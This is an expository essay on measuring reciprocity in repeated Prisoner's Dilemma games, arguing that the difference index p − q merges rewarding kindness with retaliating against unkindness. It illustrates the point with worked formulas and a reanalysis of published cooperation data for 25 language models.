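# How single reciprocity indices conflate rewarding kindness with retaliating against unkindness

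## Reciprocity in two directions and how it is measured in repeated games

Reciprocity can be positive, which means treating others better after they have been kind, or negative, which means treating them worse after they have been unkind. An agent can have one without the other. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014) collects examples of both from working life: firms pay above the market wage in the hope of extra effort, and workers who feel mistreated work less or turn out faulty products.

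Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents to deal with its suppliers. Both treat suppliers the same way by default. Agent A returns favours but does not change its behaviour after a late delivery. Agent B is uncooperative the next time it deals with a supplier who delivered late, but gives nothing extra for favours. Both agents respond in kind, so a test of whether an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's will be positive for both.

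The two agents go wrong in different ways, though. Anyone can exploit Agent A by offering a small gift, much as pharmaceutical representatives exploit the reciprocity of doctors, an example that Malmendier and colleagues also cite. Agent B can start a quarrel over an accident. If a lorry breaks down, Agent B withdraws its cooperation, and if the supplier has an agent of the same type, that agent withdraws too. The company needs to know which agent it is buying, because it would want a limit on gifts for Agent A and a way of ending quarrels for Agent B.

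People's willingness to reward kindness is only weakly related to their willingness to retaliate against unkindness, according to self-reports from 21,000 people surveyed by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2006) in *Homo Reciprocans*. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, observed behavior instead. They sorted participants into conditional cooperators, who give more to a common fund when others give more, and free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. Both groups could then pay to punish low contributors in a single round, with no future gain from doing so. Standard economic models use one parameter for both directions of reciprocity, and so predict that free riders will not punish at all. Yet 57 percent of the free riders who met someone stingier than themselves did punish, against 44 percent of the conditional cooperators.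 That comparison rests on 46 people and could easily miss a modest gap between the groups, but the free riders' rate is still far above the zero that the models predict.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the work on reciprocity uses one game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, the agent's points first and its partner's second, the game looks like this:

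| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does: 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker, 0), and any numbers with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. "Reward" and "punishment" here refer to payoffs, not to an agent's dispositions. Some researchers prefer a simpler version in which cooperating means giving up c points to give the partner a larger benefit of b points. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses this version.

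Players can't reciprocate if the game is played only once, because neither has seen the other do anything. When the same pair plays repeatedly, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. But if both know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, and the same reasoning then undermines cooperation in the round before, and so on back to the first. Most current work therefore gives the game a fixed chance of continuing after every round, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025).

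A rule for playing the repeated game specifies what a player does after any history. The simplest rules, always-cooperate and always-defect, ignore the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and he attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily predict it. His list does not include rewarding kindness, and a rule that cooperates from the start and continues to do so with a friendly partner has no way to reward that partner further.

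Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. In a long game, any error rate above zero and below one half lowers their average payoff from the 3 points a round they would earn without errors towards 2.25, which is what two players tossing coins would earn.

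Generous tit-for-tat is a repair. It always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some fixed probability. That probability has to be high enough to end the chain of defections without inviting stingier players to take advantage, and the usual choice is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the rule forgives one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 percent for these payoffs, which does not follow from the formula it prints.)

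A player using win-stay-lose-shift responds to their own last payoff, repeating their move after earning 5 or 3 and switching after 1 or 0. Two such players recover quickly from an accidental defection. The player who defected earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that the rule succeeded in evolutionary simulations. They also counted its ability to exploit unconditional cooperators as an advantage. A player who uses the rule and accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates earns 5, and so keeps defecting.

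### Cooperation after kindness, after unkindness and after neither

Two probabilities summarise how an agent treats its partner from one round to the next. Write *p* for the probability that the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, and *q* for the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. The standard rules then look like this:

| Rule | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 |
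| Always-defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 if it cooperated last round, 0 if it defected | 0 if it cooperated last round, 1 if it defected |

The first four are reactive strategies. After the opening round they depend only on the partner's last move, so *p* and *q* describe them completely. Win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the agent's own last move. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes strategies that depend on both players' last moves with four probabilities, one for each combination of those moves. An experimenter can still compute an average *p* for win-stay-lose-shift, but the result will depend on how often the agent itself had defected.

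Terms vary between papers, so the symbols are a safer guide than the names. Wolfe and Plotkin call *p* "reciprocity" and *q* "forgiveness", so in their usage always-cooperate has as much reciprocity as tit-for-tat.

Neither number shows why the agent behaves as it does. Wolfe and Plotkin show that in the cost-and-benefit version of the game, a purely selfish player gains by cooperating more whenever its partner's *p* exceeds its partner's *q* by more than c/b. So a high *p* may come from goodwill or from self-interest. Weber and colleagues reserve the term "strong" reciprocity for cases where no future benefit could explain the behaviour, and an open-ended repeated game is hardly ever such a case.

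Neither *p* nor *q* accounts for how the agent would have behaved anyway. Malmendier and colleagues give an example based on a game in which one person decides whether to share a sum of money with a passive recipient. Suppose 65 percent of people share when the recipient has done nothing beforehand, and 80 percent share when the recipient has first sent a small gift. The gift accounts for only 15 of the 80 percentage points, because 65 percent would have shared without it.

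The share that was there already is the neutral rate. Write *n* for the probability that the agent cooperates with a partner that has been neither kind nor unkind. The two dispositions are then two separate subtractions:

reward = *p* − *n*

retaliation = *n* − *q*

Reward is how much more an agent cooperates with a kind partner than with a neutral one, and retaliation is how much less it cooperates with an unkind partner than with a neutral one. An agent that cooperates 60 percent of the time with a neutral partner, 90 percent after kindness and 50 percent after unkindness has a reward of 0.3 and a retaliation of 0.1. Either quantity can be negative. A negative reward means that the agent cooperates less with a kind partner than with a neutral one, as an agent that exploits kind partners would. The neutral cooperation rate, *n*, limits what an experiment can detect, because reward cannot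 exceed 1 − *n* and retaliation cannot exceed *n*.

"Better" and "worse" are measured relative to *n*. Always-defect defects regardless of what the other player does, so its neutral rate is 0 and its retaliation is therefore also 0. A simple count would make it look like perfect retaliation because it meets every defection with a defection.

Tit-for-tat shows the difficulty more clearly, because two versions with the same *p* of 1 and *q* of 0 can differ in both reward and retaliation. These values don't determine the first move, when there is no earlier move to copy, and *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter on these rules, notes that the first move is typically a separate choice. Suppose the opening move counts as the agent's neutral behaviour. The usual version opens with cooperation, so *n* is 1, its reward is 0 and its retaliation is 1. It starts out friendly and withdraws when hurt.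 A "suspicious" version opens with defection and then copies in the same way. Its *n* is 0, which gives a reward of 1 and a retaliation of 0, because it starts out cold and warms up when treated well.

### Where a neutral rate can come from

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no neutral move, so from the second round on, the partner has always just cooperated or just defected. Other two-option games have the same gap. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) uses a reciprocity game in which a first player can hand the decision to a second player, and the payoffs make handing it over either kind or unkind. The experimenters needed a separate game to see how people chose when nobody had acted before them. Likewise, *n* for the Prisoner's Dilemma has to come from somewhere other than the ordinary rounds, and there are three usual candidates.

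The agent's first move is the easiest measure of *n* to collect, since every repeated game already contains one. But an agent may cooperate in round one because it hopes to start a run of cooperation, in which case the move reflects a plan for this partner rather than a neutral attitude to it. Each game also yields only one first move, so a good estimate of *n* takes many games.

The second candidate is a partner with no history, usually a stranger whom the agent meets once in a separate task. In an experiment, Malmendier and colleagues compared responses to a kind partner and to an unkind one with giving to a partner who had not acted. The comparison is valid as long as everything else stays equal. If the agent meets the neutral partner once but the kind partner twenty times, *p* − *n* includes the value of future rounds as well as the response to kindness.

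Third, the partner's move can come from chance, with the agent knowing that the partner did not choose to cooperate or defect. *Nice to You, Nicer to Me* (Woods and Servátka, 2016) lists the ways experimenters have taken intention out of a move: they make the choice themselves, leave it to a randomizing device, or give the partner only one option. Intention matters to people, and it matters more for harm than for help. In an experiment by Offerman, reported in *Hurting hurts more than Helping helps*, participants were 67 percent more likely to respond in kind to a deliberate hurtful choice than to an unintended one, while for helpful choices the difference was 25 percent.

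A defection made by chance still lowers the agent's score, however, so it is neutral in intention but not in outcome. Chance moves also give the experimenter two baselines, the rate of cooperation after a lucky cooperation and the rate after an unlucky defection, and the experimenter has to report which one was used in each subtraction. The three candidates can easily give three different values of *n* for the same agent. None is right for every purpose, and a figure for reward or retaliation is hard to interpret without knowing which candidate was used.

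### Three kinds of single index

Many studies skip the neutral rate and report one number for reciprocity. Their indices fall into three families.

A difference index is the agent's rate of cooperation after its partner cooperates minus its rate after its partner defects, *r* = *p* − *q*. Wolfe and Plotkin call *r* the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always-cooperate and always-defect. A correlation index measures how closely the agent's moves track its partner's previous moves over a series of rounds. A similarity index compares the agent's moves with those tit-for-tat would have made in the same position, for instance as the share of rounds in which the two agree.

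An experimenter can compute all three from an ordinary record of play, without observing the agent with a neutral partner. On each, an agent that only rewards kindness can get the same score as one that only retaliates against unkindness.

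## The difference index gives opposite agents the same score

The difference index, *r* = *p* − *q*, comes from the mathematics of reactive strategies. In *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nowak and Sigmund (1988) described such a strategy by *p*, *q*, and the probability *y* of cooperating on the first move. Many later papers use only *p* and *q*. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* leaves out the first move because it has no effect on long-run behaviour. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) also leaves it out, but notes that it does matter in the long run for tit-for-tat and its opposite, which cooperates only after a defection. The difference *p* − *q* appears throughout the formulas for long-run cooperation, in a notation that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) credits to Hofbauer and Sigmund.

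Dropping *y* makes sense for theorists who study infinitely long games. But *y* was also the nearest thing in the model to a neutral rate, and without a neutral rate nobody can divide *r* into its two parts. Adding and subtracting *n* shows why:

*r* = *p* − *q* = (*p* − *n*) + (*n* − *q*) = reward + retaliation

The neutral rate cancels out, so *r* is just the sum of reward and retaliation. An *r* of 0.6 may come from 0.6 of reward and no retaliation, or from 0.6 of retaliation and no reward. It may also come from 0.8 of reward and −0.2 of retaliation, if the agent cooperates slightly more after unkindness than with strangers.

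Wolfe and Plotkin use *r* to measure how strongly a player responds to its partner's last move. Always-cooperate and always-defect both correctly score 0 on this measure, since neither responds to anything. But *r* isn't good evidence of what kind of response an agent makes.

### Two agents with an index of 2/3

Compare an agent that only rewards with an agent that only retaliates:

| | Rewarding agent | Retaliating agent |
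|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a neutral partner (*n*) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Cooperates after cooperation (*p*) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Cooperates after defection (*q*) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Reward (*p* − *n*) | 2/3 | 0 |
| Retaliation (*n* − *q*) | 0 | 2/3 |
| Difference index (*r*) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rewarding agent is less likely than the retaliating agent to cooperate with a stranger. A partner's defection doesn't make it any less likely to cooperate, and it always cooperates after its partner does. The retaliating agent is as likely to cooperate with a partner who has just cooperated as with a stranger, but it never cooperates after a defection.

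The two agents can tie even if they have the same neutral rate. Agents A and B, the candidates for dealing with suppliers, could both have an *n* of 1/2. If Agent A has a *p* of 1 and a *q* of 1/2, while Agent B has a *p* of 1/2 and a *q* of 0, both have an *r* of 1/2.

### Cooperation between two copies

Although the two agents have the same index, they produce opposite results when each plays against a copy of itself. To see this, suppose that an agent's partner cooperates in a share *x*₁ of rounds. The agent cooperates with probability *p* after those rounds and with probability *q* after the others, so its own long-run rate of cooperation is

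*x*₂ = *p**x*₁ + *q*(1 − *x*₁) = *q* + *r**x*₁.

Wolfe and Plotkin use this relation to analyse learning. When the partner is a copy of the agent, the two rates are equal, so *x* = *q* + *r**x*, which gives

*x* = *q*/(1 − *r*).

For the rewarding agent this is (1/3)/(1/3) = 1, and for the retaliating agent it is 0/(1/3) = 0. Two rewarding agents end up cooperating in every round, and two retaliating agents end up never cooperating.

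The same relation works from one round to the next, so it also shows how quickly the pairs get there. If the first move follows the neutral rate, each member of a pair cooperates with these probabilities:

| Round | Two rewarding agents | Two retaliating agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 87% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

In round *t* the probability of cooperation is 1 − (2/3)^*t* for the rewarding pair and (2/3)^*t* for the retaliating pair. Two rewarding agents who cooperate in the same round never defect again, and two retaliating agents who defect in the same round never cooperate again. The retaliating pair is more likely to cooperate in round one, but the rewarding pair is more likely to cooperate in every later round. An experimenter who stopped after round one would therefore rank the pairs in the wrong order for any longer relationship.

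Occasional mistakes hardly change the result. If each agent makes the opposite of its intended move once in a hundred rounds, the rewarding pair still cooperates about 97 percent of the time and the retaliating pair about 3 percent.

When the two agents meet each other, the long-run rates follow from writing the relation once for each player and solving the pair of equations:

*x*₁ = (*q*₁ + *r*₁*q*₂)/(1 − *r*₁*r*₂)

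The rewarding agent cooperates in 60 percent of rounds and the retaliating agent in 40 percent. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* works through a milder version of this case. Its "Generous Reciprocator" has a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.3, and its "Suspicious Reciprocator" has 0.7 and 0.1, so *r* is 0.6 for both. When they play each other, the generous player cooperates in 9/16 of rounds and the suspicious one in 7/16. Against copies of themselves, the formula gives 3/4 for the generous player and 1/4 for the suspicious one.

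### Exchanging the labels

The rewarding agent and the retaliating agent are mirror images. Take a record of the rewarding agent's play and exchange the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, for both players. What the record now calls cooperation after cooperation was really defection after defection, so the new *p* is 1 − *q*. By the same reasoning the new *q* is 1 − *p*, and the new neutral rate is 1 − *n*:

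(*p*, *q*, *n*) → (1 − *q*, 1 − *p*, 1 − *n*)

The rewarding agent's values of 1, 1/3 and 1/3 become 2/3, 0 and 2/3, which are the retaliating agent's values. The exchange turns reward into retaliation for every agent, not just for this one:

new reward = (1 − *q*) − (1 − *n*) = *n* − *q* = old retaliation

new retaliation = (1 − *n*) − (1 − *p*) = *p* − *n* = old reward

The exchange does not change the difference index, because (1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*. Any other index that the exchange leaves unchanged also gives an agent and its mirror image the same value.

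The exchange also relabels the partner's moves, so a test in which the partner cooperates in 80 percent of rounds becomes one in which it cooperates in 20 percent. This doesn't change *r*, provided that there are enough rounds of each kind to estimate *p* and *q*. For an index that does vary with how often the partner cooperates, the argument guarantees a tie in the same test only if the partner cooperates half the time.

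LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, apply the exchange to strategies that depend on both players' last moves. They use it to match each path along which a population evolves with a mirror path that runs backward in time. Renaming the moves alone would make "cooperation" the move that withholds a benefit, so they also reverse the sign of every payoff and add a constant to recover the original game. An index that contains only moves has no payoffs, so it cannot distinguish giving a benefit from withholding one.

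An index can separate the two agents only if it treats cooperation and defection differently. The average of *p* and *q* does this, giving the rewarding agent 2/3 and the retaliating agent 1/3. But it measures how much an agent cooperates, so it would be just as high for an agent that is friendly to everybody as for one that rewards kindness.

### How much the index leaves undetermined

Since *p* equals *q* + *r* and cannot exceed 1, an agent with an *r* of zero or more can have any *q* from 0 to 1 − *r*. When *r* is 2/3, *q* can range from 0, for the retaliating agent, to 1/3, for the rewarding agent. When *r* is 0.1, *q* can range from 0 to 0.9. When *r* is 0, *q* can take any value from 0 (always-defect) to 1 (always-cooperate), including 1/2 for a player who decides by coin toss. The range shrinks to a single point, tit-for-tat, only when *r* is 1. The index is therefore least informative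 about *q* when *r* is near 0.

Wolfe and Plotkin make the same point with averages in a supplementary calculation. If *p* and *q* are random, with all values equally likely, the mean *q* among strategies with a given *r* is (1 − *r*)/2, which is halfway along the range, so we can't tell from *r* which end an agent is nearer. Under the same assumption, values of *r* close to zero are the most common, and three quarters of strategies have an *r* between −0.5 and 0.5. Real agents are not random draws and may cluster anywhere in the range.

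The formula for two copies, *q*/(1 − *r*), is *q* as a fraction of the largest value that *r* allows. So for any *r* from zero up to but not including 1, two copies of an agent may settle at any rate of cooperation from 0% to 100%, and an *r* of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any more cooperation than an *r* of 0.2.

An agent with an *r* of zero may also still reward or retaliate. Suppose an agent cooperates with strangers 90 percent of the time, and with anyone it has dealt with before 50 percent of the time, whatever they did. Its reward is −0.4 and its retaliation is 0.4, so they sum to zero. The two components can cancel only when *n* lies outside the interval between *q* and *p*. If an experimenter has measured *n* and found it inside that interval, neither component is negative and neither can be larger than *r*, so a low *r* is good evidence that both dispositions are weak.

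### The same *p* and *q* with different neutral rates

Reporting *p* and *q* separately would be an improvement, since the rewarding and retaliating agents differ in both. It would still not show how much of an agent's behaviour is reward and how much is retaliation. Here are three agents with a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2:

| Neutral rate (*n*) | Reward | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
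| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent in the top row only rewards and the agent in the bottom row only retaliates, even though they respond the same way to cooperation and the same way to defection. The retaliating agent is far kinder to strangers, cooperating with them 90 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the rewarding agent. A company would have good reason to prefer the retaliating agent unless strangers were likely to take advantage of it. "Rewarding" and "retaliating" describe the direction in which an agent moves from its starting point, not whether the agent is good or bad.

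In a long game, the difference between these two agents soon disappears. If each agent plays a copy of itself, and the first move again follows the neutral rate, the two pairs start 70 percentage points apart, but the gap shrinks by 30 percent every round. By round ten it is about 3 points, and both pairs are approaching the same long-run rate of two thirds. An experimenter who pools the rounds of a long game will therefore get almost the same record from both. But when an agent deals only briefly with each of many partners, the first few rounds make up most of what each partner experiences.

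Generous tit-for-tat is a more awkward example because, at the common payoffs, it has the same *p* and *q* as the rewarding agent but normally opens by cooperating. If the opening move counts as neutral behaviour, *n* is 1, reward is 0 and retaliation is 2/3. By this measure generous tit-for-tat is purely retaliatory, even though two copies of it cooperate as reliably as two rewarding agents.

The contrast between the rewarding pair and the retaliating pair therefore comes from *q*, not from reward and retaliation as such. The rewarding agent cooperates after one defection in three, which lets a pair recover from mutual defection, while the retaliating agent never cooperates after a defection. An experimenter should use *q* and *p* to judge whether two copies will get stuck, and the neutral rate to judge how far good or bad treatment changes the agent's behaviour.

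Some theorists have kept the first-move parameter. In the model in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024), players cooperate with partners they regard as good, and *y* is the probability of regarding a partner as good with no information about them. Without errors, a strategy cooperates fully with its own kind only if *y* and *p* are both 1. If *y* is taken as the neutral rate, every such strategy has a reward of exactly 0, and its *r* is all retaliation. Pal and colleagues also derive the most forgiving *q* at which full cooperation is stable, which on this reading sets a minimum amount of retaliation. Someone who measured *n* with strangers whom the players would never meet again might well get a lower neutral rate, and so find some reward.

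### The partner's incentive to cooperate

In the cost-and-benefit version of the game, *r* measures exactly how much of a partner's extra cooperation the agent returns. Since *x*₂ = *q* + *rx*₁, a partner that cooperates in 30 more rounds out of every 100 gets 20 more rounds of cooperation back from an agent with an *r* of 2/3. Each additional act of cooperation costs the partner *c* and brings back *br* on average, so the partner gains by cooperating when *r* exceeds *c*/*b*. Wolfe and Plotkin set *c*/*b* at 1/2 in most of their simulations, and at that ratio both the rewarding and the retaliating agent make cooperation profitable. Adding the two components is right here because a selfish partner gains as much from avoiding a retaliation as from earning a reward of the same size.

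This result holds even if the partner is more sophisticated than the agent. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, study games in which a player's payoff is the sum of one part set by its own move and another set by its partner's. They prove that a partner's payoff against a reactive player depends only on how often it makes each move. A partner that remembers the last fifty rounds earns no more than one that plays the same moves in the same proportions at random. If *r* equals *c*/*b*, cost and return cancel, and every partner earns the same amount.

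The index also predicts how cooperation changes in a population. Citing earlier work, LaPorte and colleagues report that when everyone plays the same reactive strategy and the population evolves in small steps, cooperation increases if *p* − *q* is greater than *c*/*b*.

For the individual learners that Wolfe and Plotkin model, the partner's *q* matters as well as its *r*. The model's formulas give the rate at which a learner's payoff rises as it increases its own *p* or *q*. For a learner that always defects, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/2, the rates against the rewarding agent are 1/18 for *p* and 1/9 for *q*. Against the retaliating agent they are 0 and 1/6. Both pairs add up to 1/6, as the agents' equal values of *r* would suggest. But the retaliating agent never cooperates with a defector, so the learner has no cooperation to respond to, and raising *p* alone doesn't change its payoff. It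 can improve only by raising *q*, which means cooperating after the agent has defected.

The threshold rises when games are short, because the game may end before the agent can respond to the partner's cooperation. If another round follows with probability δ, Pal and colleagues find that the threshold for direct reciprocity is *c*/(*b*δ). With *c*/*b* at 1/2, an *r* of 2/3 is enough only when δ is above 3/4, or when games average more than four rounds. They use the term "cooperation rewarding zone" for the set of strategies that make constant cooperation a partner's best reply. In long enough games, the retaliating agent, which rewards nothing, also belongs to that zone.

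All of this assumes that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one fixed amount and raises the partner's by another. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 points against a cooperator but by 1 point against a defector. A partner that switches from constant defection to constant cooperation still gains, but by 2/3 of a point per round against the rewarding agent and 1 point against the retaliating one. Equal values of *r* therefore no longer mean equal incentives.

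A third option can change the partner's best choice. A supplier, for instance, can deliver late, do what the contract requires, or go out of its way to help. Lesigang and colleagues analyse a game with such a middle move, which they call moderation. In their simulations, a player who moderates lowers their own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 2, while a player who fully cooperates lowers their own by 1 and raises the other player's by between 2.2 and 4.

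Suppose that full cooperation gives 3, that both agents only ever cooperate fully or defect, and that they treat moderation as neither kind nor unkind, so that they respond to it at their neutral rates. A partner that makes the same move in every round then earns the following:

| Partner's constant move | Against the rewarding agent | Against the retaliating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 2 | 1 |
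| Moderation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Defection | 1 | 0 |

A selfish partner needs to consider only these three moves, because there is always a best reply to a reactive player that repeats one move. The partner does best by cooperating fully with the rewarding agent and stopping at moderation with the retaliating agent, since moderation is enough to avoid retaliation and further effort would earn nothing. Both agents still have a *p* − *q* of 2/3.

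## A reciprocity index for 25 language models

Researchers already use the difference index to compare language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and Affonso used these to compute each model's *p* and *q*, then subtracted one from the other and called the result the reciprocity index.

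Four of the ten cooperation games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs. Three are public goods games, in which four players each decide how many of ten tokens to put into a common pool. In the other three, players harvest a shared resource that can collapse, split a restaurant bill equally regardless of what each ordered, or decide whether to visit a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. The prompt contains a description of the payoffs in words, a list of all earlier moves, and the total number of rounds. Neutral letters such as J and F replace "cooperate" and "defect".

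Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed programs, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models played only against the fixed programs, with one trial each. The 13 programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma include always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and one that moves at random.

Affonso calculates *p* and *q* by pairing the partner's move in each round with the model's move in the next, then pooling the pairs across games and partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8 percent of its partners' cooperative moves and after 4.5 percent of their defections, so its index is 88.3 percentage points, the highest of the 25. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest positive index, at 1.1 points.

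Newer models have since replaced these, so Affonso's figures are a poor guide to current models. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *From Apology to Action*, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) covers GPT Sol 5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Affonso's figures are still useful for testing the index because they include real cases of models that behave differently but score the same.

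### Models with nearly the same index

| Model | *p* (%) | *q* (%) | Index (points) | Two copies, long run (%) | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 | 32 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.0 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 8 | Weak reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 63.4 | 14 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.4 | 1 | Grudge-holder |

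DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 Nano are about one point apart on the index, but R1 cooperates almost four times as often after a defection. Both belong to the group of 16 that played each other, so they faced much the same opponents. The fifth column uses the formula for two copies of a reactive agent, *q*/(1 − *r*), which predicts that two copies of R1 would cooperate in about a third of rounds and two copies of GPT-4.1 Nano in about a twelfth. These figures are rough, since language models can respond to more than the last move, but a fourfold difference is large for two models with such similar index scores.

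Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also one point apart. Haiku cooperated after about one defection in twenty, and Gemini after one in 243. This comparison is weaker because Haiku played against both programs and other models, while Gemini played only against programs. A model that keeps playing against always-defect has little reason to cooperate after a defection, so *q* depends partly on which defectors it has played.

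### Six types from two probabilities

Affonso also plots the models with *p* on the horizontal axis and *q* on the vertical. Models with the same index lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, and their position along the line shows how cooperative they are. R1 and GPT-4.1 Nano are on nearly the same line but well apart, so the plot shows a difference in cooperativeness that the subtraction removes. The caption describes the diagonal as random play, which is too narrow because every agent that ignores its partner's last move is on it, including always-cooperate and always-defect.

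The paper's main text speaks of four types of model, but its supplement defines six:

| Type | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | above 60% | below 10% |
| Grudge-holder | above 60% | below 3% |
| Moderate reciprocator | at least 40% | below *p*, but fails the strict test |
| Weak reciprocator | 20% to 40% | below *p* |
| Unconditional defector | below 20% | below 10% |
| Anti-reciprocator | any | above *p* |

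These rules distinguish the two worked examples better than the index does. The rewarding agent (*p* = 1, *q* = 1/3) is a moderate reciprocator, and the retaliating agent (*p* = 2/3, *q* = 0) is a grudge-holder. But an agent with a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2 is a moderate reciprocator whether its neutral rate is 0.2, which makes it purely rewarding, or 0.9, which makes it purely retaliatory. Always-cooperate has no type because its *p* and *q* are equal.

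The paper lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, but its *p* of 72.2 percent and *q* of 1.5 percent make it a grudge-holder under the 3 percent rule. The other 24 labels fit the rules. The error matters because Affonso presents grudge-holding as a trait of Google's Gemini 3 models and connects it to their behaviour in the last round, when they stop cooperating altogether. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also nearly stops cooperating in the last round, with its cooperation falling from 47.1 percent in round 9 to 1.5 percent in round 10.

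For some of the frontier models, the data are also too thin to say which side of the 3 percent line they are on. Gemini 3 Pro's *q* of 2.8 percent comes from 5 cooperative moves after 181 defections. Affonso uses Wilson intervals, a standard way of putting a margin of error on a proportion, which work better than the simplest method when the proportion is near 0 or 1. For *k* cooperative moves out of *N*, the 95 percent interval is

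(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*N* − *k*)/*N* + *z*²/4)) / (*N* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

With *k* = 5 and *N* = 181, this is (6.92 ± 4.73)/184.84, or 1.2 to 6.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which is labelled a strict reciprocator, cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, which gives 2.3 to 8.6 percent. The two intervals mostly overlap and both include 3 percent, so there is little evidence for giving the models different labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro's label is better supported because its interval ends at 2.3 percent.

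Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the 181 pairs as independent. They come from only 61 games, and two players stuck in mutual defection produce one near-identical pair after another. If the pairs held only as much information as 61 independent ones, Gemini 3 Pro's interval would run from 0.7 to 10.4 percent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling whole games instead of single rounds. Affonso also ran only one trial per combination for the frontier models, so nobody can tell how much a model's play varies when it meets the same program in the same game again.

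### Round 1 as a provisional neutral rate

Affonso does not measure a neutral rate, but the paper does give round-by-round cooperation for nine of the models. Taking round 1 as *n* splits each index into its two parts, in percentage points:

| Model | Round 1 (*n*) | *p* | *q* | Reward | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.8 | 4.5 | −7.2 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 91.7 | 4.1 | −8.3 | 95.9 |
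| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 90.4 | 4.1 | −9.6 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 88.7 | 8.8 | −11.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | −17.5 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 | −9.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 12.5 | 6.1 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |

On these figures, none of the nine models noticeably rewards cooperation, and the reciprocity they show is retaliation. Opus 4.6 cooperates less often after its partner cooperates than before its partner has moved, although Affonso describes *p* as a measure of how reliably a model rewards cooperation.

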